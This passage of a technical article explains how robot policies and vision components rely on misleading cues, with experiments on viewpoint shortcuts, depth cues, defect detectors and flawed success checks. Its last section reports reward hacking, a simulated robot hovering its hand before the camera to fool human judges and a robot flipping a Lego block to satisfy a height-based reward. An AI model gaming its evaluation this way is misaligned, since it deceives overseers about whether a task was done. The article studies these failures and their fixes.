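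Now take two datasets of equal size that have no positions and no viewpoints in common, and assume that position and viewpoint vary independently within each. Identifying a position takes one bit to say which dataset it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty within a dataset. The same goes for viewpoints:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2

H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂)) / 2

A viewpoint reveals which dataset an image came from, because no viewpoint occurs in both. That is one bit of information about the position. It reveals nothing more, because the two factors are independent within each dataset, so I(u, v) = 1. Writing C for the sum of the four within-dataset entropies gives

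Ī(u, v) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each dataset has one position and one viewpoint, all four entropies are 0, so C = 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so C = 8 and the result is 4/12, or 1/3. The table adds two cases in between.

| In each dataset | C | Ī | What the viewpoint reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
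| 1 position, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | The exact position |
| 1 position, 4 viewpoints | 4 | 1/2 | The exact position |
| 4 positions, 1 viewpoint | 4 | 1/2 | Which four of the eight positions are possible |
| 4 positions, 4 viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | Which four of the eight positions are possible |

The viewpoint gives one bit of information about the position in every row, so more variety lowers Ī only by raising the total uncertainty in the denominator. The two middle rows have the same Ī, even though a policy could do the whole task from the viewpoint alone in the second row but not in the third. A developer worried about this shortcut should divide I(u, v) by H(u) instead, which gives 1 for the top two rows and 1/3 for the bottom two.

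The independence assumption ignores links between background and task within a single dataset, and Xing and colleagues found such links in OXE. In one collection from Berkeley, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time while the tasks also changed, much as the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs changed from day to day. Another collection consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In such data, the background helps predict the task even within one dataset, so the formula understates how closely the two are linked.

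The formula also does not cover datasets that share values. Xing and colleagues derive an incorrect upper limit for that case, which falls to zero when every value occurs in both datasets. Suppose both datasets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but one uses position A 90% of the time and viewpoint A 90% of the time, while the other uses each of them 10% of the time. Ī is then about 0.32, above the supposed limit of zero. Sharing values removes the link completely only if the datasets also use them at suitable rates.

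### Changing the data and watching the robot

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO with a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. They built two datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and tested each set of positions from the other dataset's angles. They counted successes, and people also watched the videos to give each trial a shortcut score. A trial scored 1 if the policy clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even if it failed.

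The three policies were two VLAs, π₀ and the small MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no written instruction. At the worst settings, all three relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening each range of angles or moving the two ranges closer together reduced the shortcuts in all three. More bowl positions in each dataset helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, possibly because it had no instruction indicating which part of the image mattered. The shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so a policy that has stopped doing the wrong task can still fail at the right one.

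Variety may not explain the whole improvement, because widening the ranges around fixed centres also narrowed the gap between the ranges and brought the training angles closer to the test angles. The experiments are good evidence that the make-up of the data can create or remove a shortcut. But they don't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary datasets, because the researchers looked for the settings at which each policy's behaviour changed.

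In another experiment, adding viewpoints reduced MiniVLA's success on new combinations to zero. Xing and colleagues began with two viewpoints and ten tasks, each with its own bowl position. With five tasks per viewpoint, the formula gives an Ī of about 0.46. They then gave every task its own viewpoint, making ten. Each viewpoint now identified the exact task, so the true Ī was 1. Entering five positions and five viewpoints per dataset into the formula would give 0.30 and wrongly predict an improvement, because position and viewpoint were no longer independent within each dataset.

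The researchers also trained π₀ on a real arm with a tissue bag and a snack bag, both of which stayed on the table throughout. A left-hand camera filmed 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, and a right-hand camera filmed 20 with the snack bag. When the researchers swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per combination, the policy succeeded in 4 of 20 trials and had a shortcut score of 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on the swapped combinations and its shortcut score fell to 0.

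The new recordings never showed the tissue bag task from the right or the snack bag task from the left. They worked because each viewpoint now appeared with two different tasks, so the policy could no longer match the demonstrations without using the instruction. The extra data may have helped in other ways too, but a test without new demonstrations supports the same explanation. An image generator redrew every recording from the other camera's viewpoint, and success rose to 0.55.

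### The bookshelf experiment

A cue can mislead a robot even if it is an imperfect guide to the right action. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real arm that had to take a book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the arm could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically so that the upper book would not fall. People recorded 120 demonstrations, with this mix of backgrounds:

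| Situation and correct movement | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, pull horizontally | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, pull vertically | 20 | 40 |

A rule based only on the background, pulling horizontally for white and vertically for dark, would match 100 of the 120 demonstrations, while a rule based on whether a book lay on top would match all of them. In 25 trials, all with a white background, the trained policy succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The training data included stacked books against a white background, but too few to remove the correlation between background and pulling direction.

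To find the demonstrations responsible, the researchers scored each of the 25 trials as 1 for a success or −1 for a failure. For every demonstration, they then estimated how the average score would change if training gave that demonstration slightly more weight. The estimate uses the network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the policy for each demonstration. The most harmful demonstrations were horizontal pulls against the white background. There were too many of them, though none was faulty individually. After the researchers rebalanced the data and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11.

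Other ways of cleaning the data failed here because they also relied on proxies. One method trained a classifier to distinguish successful trials from failed ones. The failures involved stacked books, so the classifier linked failure to the stacked book instead of the background. Filtering demonstrations on that basis would remove the examples the robot needed. A different method favoured consistent demonstrations, so it kept the horizontal pulls, which varied less.

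### Causal confusion

*CUPID* describes the bookshelf failure as a possible case of causal confusion, which researchers had earlier studied in driving and video games. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One receives images of the dashboard and the view through the windscreen, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network drives better, despite having less information, because it has to use the road.

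The cup and the bowl went together because of a person's habit, which another demonstrator might not share. But braking turns on the dashboard light, so the two occur together in every recording, however varied the roads and drivers are. Testing on held-back recordings does not expose the problem, because the light predicts braking there too.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. In Pong, a network given this number predicted expert moves left out of training better than a network without it, but played worse. The researchers also cite earlier results from a driving simulator. A network given the car's past positions predicted driving left out of training better than one without them, but it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

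As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n input factors, by blanking out a random selection each time and telling the network which ones were missing. The program then tried different subsets in the game and used the scores to choose which factors to keep. On two simple control tasks, it found the right factors after tens of attempts. The method requires another program to split the image into factors beforehand. It also requires the robot to try out bad policies, which does little harm in Pong but could be dangerous on a road. De Haan and colleagues tested the method only in simplified settings.

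Later methods rely on knowing more about the cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that copy their own previous action. Because the cue is known, its method can work from recordings alone, without trial and error. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network towards the relevant parts of the image, so developers need to collect gaze data.

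### Training remedies and what they cost

If developers know which cue misleads the robot, they can record demonstrations that break the link between that cue and the task, as Xing and colleagues did with the third object. Synthetic images can also weaken the link. In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues digitally swapped objects between scenes, which reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

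In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that adding too many synthetic images can dilute what a robot learns from real recordings and make training unstable. They choose the proportion of synthetic images by measuring features of the mixed dataset before training. Testing each proportion would take a lot of computing time, since a single training run of π₀ took about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. They report that their method improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54%.

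Rebalancing, as in the bookshelf experiment, needs no new demonstrations. However, Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that scoring every demonstration takes about as much computing as training the policy. Developers also have to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and they have to test the robot in conditions where the cue misleads it. If every bookshelf trial had paired a white background with a single book, there might have been no failures to trace.

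Two methods from the autumn of 2026 change how the network learns. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, began by training different VLAs on the same data, using Xing and colleagues' viewpoint test. When the two viewpoints were far apart, π₀ attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials with new combinations, while a smaller model called SmolVLA never did. The training data alone therefore do not determine whether a model learns the shortcut. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it completed the right task in only 10% of those trials. Replacing the vision-language network inside SmolVLA with an earlier version raised the shortcut rate to 45%.

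Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features alone. Training minimises

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action is the error in the robot's movements, L_task is the classifier's error, and w sets how much the classifier matters. There is one twist. The classifier's own weights change to reduce L_task, but the visual part of the policy changes to increase it. The visual features keep shifting as a result, which makes them an unreliable guide to the task, while the instruction stays the same.

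With scrubbing, π₀'s success on new combinations rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on familiar combinations. Its successor, π₀.₅, had much less consistent results. One of three training runs still produced shortcuts in about 90% of trials, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot with misleading cup colours and backgrounds, one SmolVLA variant went from 0% to 100% on new combinations, though in only a single training run.

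Scrubbing adds little computing, but it requires a task label for every demonstration and a separate value of w for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues used values from 0.175 to 12, chosen partly by checking success on the new combinations. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't run that check, so the reported results are closer to a best case than to what such a developer should expect. The team also tested only two tasks at a time.

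Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a method called DILL in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They make copies of robot recordings with changes such as a new viewpoint, background or lighting. They then train two encoders, which are networks that summarise a clip as a list of numbers. The first learns to give similar summaries for a clip and its altered copies, and the second for different clips with the same alteration. Training also pushes the two kinds of summary to be unrelated, so that one describes the task and the other the appearance. The policy then learns to predict the task summary of the next few moments and to act on that prediction.

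On a real arm, DILL raised the success rate on instructions with swapped colours and viewpoints from 29.7% to 80.2% and cut the shortcut rate from 47.2% to zero. A version that used the present task summary instead of predicting the next one did about as well, at 83.3%. Separating task from appearance, rather than prediction, therefore seems to have removed the shortcut. DILL also helped with shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which the altered copies had not included. It succeeded 82.0% of the time under those conditions, compared with 64.0% for the ordinary policy.

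Training the encoders required 157,661 recordings, although other developers could reuse the encoders. On the standard LIBERO tasks, DILL scored 81.6%, while two rivals scored above 95%. Kim and colleagues' base model scored 82.0% with ordinary training on the same altered data, so the shortfall probably comes from that model and not from DILL. DILL covers only visual cues, so it would not correct a link between the task and, for example, object layout or instruction wording.

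| Remedy | Success where the cue misleads | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Film a third object from both viewpoints (Xing and colleagues) | 20% to 75%, real arm | New recordings; developers must know the cue |
| Generate the missing viewpoints (Xing and colleagues) | 20% to 55%, real arm | Image generation; developers must know the cue |
| Rebalance the demonstrations (*CUPID*) | 44% to 84%, real arm | Trials that expose the failure; about as much computing as training the policy |
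| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | 0% to 48%, simulated, π₀ | Task labels; tuning for each model; sometimes lower success on familiar combinations |
| DILL (Kim and colleagues) | 29.7% to 80.2%, real arm | Pretraining on 157,661 recordings; a chosen set of visual alterations |

These figures come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the five remedies. All of the remedies require retraining, unlike corrections applied while the robot runs.

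Success in the viewpoint tests also does not show that a policy has learned grounding, the ability to find the object named in an instruction in the current image. In the simulated tests, each instruction was paired with one bowl position, and the researchers changed only the viewpoint. On Xing and colleagues' real arm, the bags shifted only slightly between demonstrations. A policy could therefore pass by using an instruction shortcut, going to where the named object stood in training. Task scrubbing might even encourage this shortcut, because it makes the policy rely more on the instruction. Only trials with moved objects would reveal the problem.

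## Vision components that measure the wrong cue

Xing and colleagues had to infer each policy's rule from where the arm went. A component that outputs a distance or a label is easier to examine, because a tester can change one cue in the image and see whether the output changes. Such tests have revealed proxies in several kinds of component, and a related test revealed a proxy inside robot policies.

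| Component | Intended output | Cue | Revealing test | Where the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth network for road scenes | Distance to an obstacle | Height in the image of the point where the obstacle meets the road | Paste in cars whose size and position disagree | Tilted camera; objects with no strong edge at the ground |
| Photo classifier | Whether the picture shows a horse | A copyright tag | Remove the tag, or add it to a picture of a car | Untagged horses; tagged pictures of other things |
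| Defect detector | Whether a part is faulty | Difference from the training images | Photograph the same parts in different light | Good parts in unfamiliar light |
| Robot policy | Where the camera is relative to the robot | The table and floor in the background | Move the robot and table between trials | A rearranged workspace |

### Distance from a single image

A single photograph does not determine distance, because a small car nearby and a large one farther away can cover the same pixels. A network that estimates depth from one image has to use other cues. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) investigates which cues were used by MonoDepth, a network trained on road scenes filmed from a car (the KITTI dataset). MonoDepth outputs a depth map, with a distance for every pixel.

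The researchers considered two cues most likely. If the network recognises a car and has learned how tall cars are, it can use the car's apparent size:

Z = f · H / h

Z is the distance, f the camera's focal length in pixels, H the car's real height and h its height in the image. The other cue is the car's vertical position. On a flat road, nearer objects meet the ground lower in the image, so

Z = f · Y / y

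where Y is the camera's height above the road and y is how far below the horizon the car's bottom edge appears. This formula works for an object of any size, but it needs a flat road and a known camera position.

Suppose f is 800 pixels, the camera is 1.6 metres above the road and the car is 1.5 metres tall. In an ordinary photograph the two formulas agree, but an edited image can make them disagree:

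| Image | Bottom edge below horizon | Height of car in image | Distance from position | Distance from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m | 64 pixels | 60 pixels | 20 m | 20 m |
| Car at 40 m | 32 pixels | 30 pixels | 40 m | 40 m |
| Car from 20 m, shrunk but not moved | 64 pixels | 30 pixels | 20 m | 40 m |
| Car from 20 m, moved up but not shrunk | 32 pixels | 60 pixels | 40 m | 20 m |

Van Dijk and de Croon made test images by cutting objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI photographs and pasting them into plausible places, such as an empty lane. They simulated distances from 1 to 3 times the original, in steps of 0.1. They changed both the size and position of the objects in one set of images, only the position in another, and only the size in a third. They then read the estimated depth from a flat patch around the car's lights, so that the car's apparent length would not affect the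 measurement.

When both cues changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance, so the pasting had not disrupted them. When only the position changed, the estimates followed the simulated distance, though they were slightly too large and varied more. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same. The network therefore relied mainly on position, although the extra variation suggests that size had some influence.

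Horswill chose the same cue for the robot Polly and wrote down the conditions it depends on. MonoDepth learned to use the cue without its developers choosing it. Its accuracy on KITTI could not reveal this, because the camera in KITTI is fixed to the car and the roads are mostly flat.

Van Dijk and de Croon simulated camera tilts of up to two or three degrees by cropping images at different heights. For each pixel that the real horizon moved, the horizon implied by the depth map moved only 0.71 pixels. In unedited images, where braking and bumps had tilted the camera slightly, it moved 0.60 pixels. MonoDepth thus corrected for only part of the tilt, so its estimated distances to obstacles changed.

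In the numerical example, tipping the camera down by one degree moves everything in the image up by about 14 pixels. A car at 40 metres then appears 18 pixels below the original horizon line, and calculating its distance as if the camera were level gives 71 metres. Correcting 71% of the tilt reduces the estimate to about 46 metres.

To detect an object, MonoDepth also needed a strong edge where the object met the road. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both appear, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its two doors. Cars in KITTI nearly always have such a shadow. When the researchers removed the middle of a car but left its bottom and side edges, the depth map still showed an almost complete car. A driving system that depended on this network alone could treat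 an unfamiliar obstacle as empty road.

### Newer models and misleading depth cues

Van Dijk and de Croon tested one network trained on one dataset, and depth networks have changed a lot since. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, describes early networks that generalised poorly beyond their training domains and recent ones that learn from tens of millions of images. These images come from cameras at many heights and angles, so a rule tied to one camera position should be less useful. This is a reason to expect improvement, but only a test with conflicting cues could confirm it.

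*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that visual illusions consistently misled leading single-image depth networks, much as they mislead people. Its remedy is to add depth calculated by matching two views of the scene. The result shows that these networks still depend on cues within the picture, but not whether they would judge a pasted car's distance by its size or its position.

Two studies from 2026 put size and position in conflict for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions about which of two objects is closer by the objects' heights in the image. In "consistent" questions the farther object is higher, as is usual in photographs, and in "counter" questions it is lower. The benchmark CV-Bench-3D has 363 consistent questions, 65 counter questions and 172 in which the heights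 are too similar to classify. A program that only compared the objects' heights in the image would answer 85% of the classified questions correctly.

The largest model Min and colleagues tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 73.3% of consistent questions correctly on EmbSpatial-Bench but only 41.7% of counter ones. The gap was much smaller on CV-Bench-3D, at 98.1% against 90.8%. Photographs contain other cues, so the researchers also rendered a tunnel in which objects could sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel changes its height in the image but not its distance. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had an average correctness score of 0.776 when height agreed with distance and 0.360 when it did not.

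Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models on two depth cues, size and vertical position. In rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the closer object 94.4% of the time when the cues were helpful, 50.2% when size was misleading and 42.8% when vertical position was misleading. In real photographs, the corresponding scores were 89.2%, 77.5% and 75.0%. Vertical position was the more misleading cue for eight of the eleven models, and larger models were not reliably better.

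Models can make these errors even when their internal representations contain the correct depth order. Zou and Marttinen trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations of the two objects. In the rendered scenes with misleading positions, the classifier gave the correct order 99.0% of the time, while the model itself was correct 42.8% of the time. Strengthening this depth signal inside the model raised its accuracy in those scenes to 71.4%.

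Both teams tested openly available models, so their results may not hold for the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The results also don't show that a robot built on one of the tested models would reach to the wrong depth, because robot training changes the model and many robots have several cameras or a depth sensor.

### Horses, copyright tags and backgrounds

Classifiers can also get the right label from the wrong part of a picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compares two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older statistical method, and the other was a deep neural network. Both scored well on horses, but heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision showed that the neural network used the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier often used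 a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which the dataset's organisers had not noticed for years. The researchers edited the images to check what the heatmaps suggested. Removing the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's horse score but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

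Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped this classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures by similarity and found that some decisions rested on the tag, others on the horse and rider, and others on wooden hurdles. A tester who checked only untagged pictures could have concluded that the classifier recognised horses reasonably well.

The neural network used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. It needed square images, so the software padded the edges of any that were not square. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky, and the network partly relied on it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another neural network, VGG16, on the same photographs and found that the horse tag also contributed to its horse label, although this evidence came from a heatmap and not from removing the tag.

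Backgrounds can mislead a classifier, just as tags can. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails, and notes that a boat may be on a trailer. Texture was another common cue. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks of the time tended to label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

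These examples are old. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a far larger network, mostly classified images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. This is evidence of progress on texture, but a developer cannot infer from it whether a new classifier relies on a tag or background peculiar to its own training set. Removing the suspected cue from some images and adding it to others is still a good way to check.

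### Near-perfect scores in industrial inspection

Factories cannot foresee every fault, so researchers often train a defect detector only on images of good parts. The detector then scores each new image by how much it differs from the training images. This difference is a proxy for a fault, so the detector can raise a false alarm when a good part looks unusual, for instance under a new lamp, and can miss a fault that barely changes the image.

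The best-known benchmark for such detectors, MVTec AD, has 15 kinds of object and surface. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a leading detector in *Reproducing INP-Former* and matched its published score of 99.7. This score, image AUROC, is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen faulty part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50.

With so many methods close to the maximum, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*. It covers eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping ones, under several lighting conditions, and some of the defects are extremely small. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained the same detector on the new dataset, and it scored 63.4.

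Changed lighting explains only a small part of this fall. Under regular lighting alone, the detector scored 68.2, so it still fell by about 31 of the 36 points. The harder products and defects probably account for most of that loss. Liang and Osorio Rivera also prepared the images differently in the two runs. They cropped the edges off the older benchmark's images but used whole images from AD 2, which has defects at the borders. They trained only once on AD 2, and the lighting comparison used between 4 and 12 good images per product and condition, so small differences mean little.

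A lighting problem may also not show up in AUROC. If a dimmer lamp raises every part's anomaly score by the same amount, faulty parts still rank above good ones, so the AUROC under that lighting does not change. But a factory that rejects every part above a fixed score would start throwing away good ones.

In a 2025 competition, detectors had to mark the faulty pixels in each image. They were scored by F1, which depends on a fixed threshold and combines the share of marked pixels that were really faulty with the share of faulty pixels that were marked. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same scenes under regular lighting and under a mixture of familiar and new lighting. The score of MSFlow, an older method, fell from 21.8 under regular lighting to 9.0 under the mixture, while the winning entry's score fell only from 53.8 to 51.4.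 Many entrants had trained on artificially altered images to prepare for changes in lighting.

Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, raised the scores to 57.4 and 54.4. Their results for individual products help to separate a lighting problem from a task that is simply harder:

| Detector and product | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
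| EfficientAD, rice | 15.0 | 0.5 | Weak already, then defeated by the change of light |
| EfficientAD, cans | 0.8 | 0.1 | Fails even in familiar light |
| SuperADD, rice | 73.8 | 74.3 | Copes with the change of light |
| SuperADD, cans | 11.6 | 0.4 | Has both problems |

Because the scenes are the same, a large drop between the columns suggests that the lighting caused the errors, while a low score in both suggests that the defects are hard to detect. Roming and colleagues describe the defects on cans in the public test images as barely visible to the human eye, so missing them is not evidence that a system measures the wrong cue. SuperADD's average fell by only 3 points under mixed lighting, so most of its remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of the task, which includes marking a defect's exact outline.

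Small defects were a weakness on the original benchmark too. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold at two standard deviations above the average score of good parts. Of the 250 MVTec AD images with the smallest defects, only 63.6% scored above it, even though the detector's AUROC was 99.7. Product type may explain some of the difference, since the comparison pooled all 15 categories. A buyer who needs to catch fine cracks should ask for results by defect size.

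The plain, uniform backgrounds of MVTec AD also made high scores easier to achieve. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced them with random textures while keeping the same parts and defects. Popular methods lost 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. The drop must therefore come from the new backgrounds or from how the researchers blended them in. Finding the part first and inspecting only that region reduced the problem.

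Some high scores partly reflect how researchers ran the tests. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) criticises the common practice of using test results to choose when to stop training, which lets the test set influence the model it is meant to evaluate. It also criticises cropping images to the centre, which reduces false alarms at the edges but would miss defects there in a real factory.

Detecting defects can be even harder outside the factory. *Kaputt* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 230,000 images of retail goods, with over 48,000 different objects in varied positions. No leading anomaly detector scored above 56.96 in AUROC, which is close to guessing. The paper attributes this to the detectors' difficulty in using normal examples when position and appearance vary so much. This suggests that difference from the reference images is a poor proxy for damage in these conditions, because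 a good item can differ from them more than a damaged one does.

### Camera position read from the background

A robot policy that uses an external camera has to relate the image to the robot's movements. If the camera faces the robot, an object on the left of the image is on the robot's right. A policy without a separate measurement of the camera's position has to estimate it from the image, and background features such as the table and floor are convenient landmarks. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the viewpoint itself indicated the task.

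Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, tested this with six simulated tasks, each in two versions. In the fixed version, the robot always stood in the same place relative to the table and floor. In the randomised version, the researchers moved the robot on the table and the table on the floor, so that neither the table nor the floor indicated where the camera was relative to the robot. The camera position varied widely in both versions. The ACT policy did worse in the randomised version of every task.

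Randomised scenes might simply be harder because they vary more. To test the camera explanation, Jiang and colleagues gave the policy the camera's position and direction directly. For each pixel, they supplied six numbers:

r = (d, p × d)

Here d is the direction of that pixel's viewing ray, p is the position of the camera, and × is the cross product. Two cameras side by side that point the same way have the same d but different values of p × d, so the policy can tell them apart without using the table's appearance. This information helped ACT in both versions but more in the randomised one, as expected if the policy had been using the background to locate the camera.

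Information about the camera's position raised average success for all three policies, but by very different amounts. SmolVLA's success rate at lifting an object rose from 19.6% to 54.4%, while ACT's success rate at rolling a ball rose only from 28.7% to 29.7%. This information evidently solves only part of some tasks. In tests on a real arm, the researchers covered the background with green cloth to remove its landmarks. The camera information improved results on all three tasks for both policies they tested, though they ran only 21 trials per setting.

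Filming from more positions also helps, but without the camera information a policy needed several times as many cameras to reach the same performance. Jiang and colleagues' method requires an accurate camera position, and they warn that errors in estimating it, for example in front of featureless surfaces, can cause errors in the arm's movements. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) summarizes how the robot and objects move and makes only that summary independent of viewpoint, because a summary of the whole image can mix the relevant movement with the static background.

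## Success checks that reward the appearance of success

Researchers who hide the background from a robot still need a success check, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether each trial succeeded. The check is in effect a second vision system, and it can depend on a proxy just as the robot can. A check that relies on appearance will pass an attempt that only looks successful.

### The hand that hovered in front of the object

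OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned from people who watched it and judged what they saw, rather than from a written rule defining a grasp. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the training method. A person compares two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls them equal. A network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment a number, and the totals for the two clips, R₁ and R₂, determine the prediction:

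P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. A second program adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. People then compare clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The judges of the grasping robot had the same trouble with depth as a network working from a single photograph, because a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. They would prefer either view to an obvious miss, but would have little reason to prefer a real grasp to an apparent one. The reward model could therefore learn only whether the hand looked like it was grasping the ball from that camera. Hovering earned about as much reward as grasping and was probably easier, since it required no contact. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", but the training method can produce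 them without any intent to deceive, because it reinforces whatever the judges prefer.

More clips from the same camera would have had the same ambiguity. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. A side camera or a contact sensor could also have revealed the gap between hand and object.

A flawed check does more harm in training than in testing. In a test, a policy benefits from the flaw only if its behaviour happens to exploit it. Training searches for behaviour that earns reward, so it tends to find behaviour that exploits the flaw.

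### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it is good at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coded condition in a simulator | Exact positions, speeds and contacts | Anything its author left out or measured indirectly |
| Person watching video | Whether the result fits the sense of the instruction | Depth, contact and force that the camera does not show |
| Vision-language model | Which object moved, and roughly where | The same things as a person, and sometimes details that are plainly visible |
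| Physical measurement, such as weight | Whether the gripper is really carrying something | Which object it is, which way up it is, and whether it is damaged |

Physical measurements work best when they cover what the camera cannot show. A scale in the wrist would have revealed that the hovering hand was holding nothing, because it would have registered no extra weight. But the scale could not distinguish a red mug from a blue one of the same weight.

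### Coded checks

A simulator tracks every object's position, so a coded check doesn't have to interpret an image. But whoever writes the check must still define success, and can leave things out as easily as in any other requirement. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

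*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search for such errors in three current benchmarks. A language model read each task's instruction and code, looked for situations in which the two would conflict, and recreated them in the simulator. A second model, which had not seen the code, judged images of the result. The search covered 142 tasks and found 61 defects in 49 of them. Forty were false positives, which credit a failed attempt, and 21 were false negatives, which reject a successful one. Two people checked and confirmed all 61. The true number may be higher, because the language model proposed at most four situations per task.

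In one task, the robot had to place an object on a stand. The check required the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper to have received the command to open. It did not measure the object's height or whether the fingers had actually opened, so it recorded a success while the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. The command had worked as a proxy for letting go in the demonstrations used to validate the check.

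Other checks were too strict, so coded checks don't always inflate scores. One rejected a stapler for being turned by 5 degrees, although the robot had placed it correctly on a mat and the instruction didn't specify an angle. In the benchmark RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects were false positives, but in RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 were false negatives.

Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same runs. On RoboTwin 2.0, the success rate of the VLA π₀.₅ fell from 46.2% to 42.3%. On RoboDojo, the success rate of the policy VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. No policy changed rank on any of the three benchmarks, but results on individual tasks changed much more than the overall rates. In a task that required pressing a bell, the old check counted a run as a success even if the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. After the repair, X-VLA's success rate on this task fell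 from 95% to 20% and π₀.₅'s fell to 0%, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes.

### Successes that do not last

One of the old checks accepted a stack of three blocks that was already toppling. The benchmark ended the trial as soon as the condition held, so it never recorded the collapse. Song and colleagues' repaired checks require success to last for one second.

*ManipScope* (2026) records a success as soon as its condition holds. For placements, the object must also be moving at less than 0.08 metres per second, which rules out a falling object but not necessarily a stack that has just begun to tip. *Embodied Playground* (2026) requires books on a shelf to stay in place for half a second and the rings of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle to stay in place for one second. Even a one-second check may end before a slowly rolling ball falls off a table.

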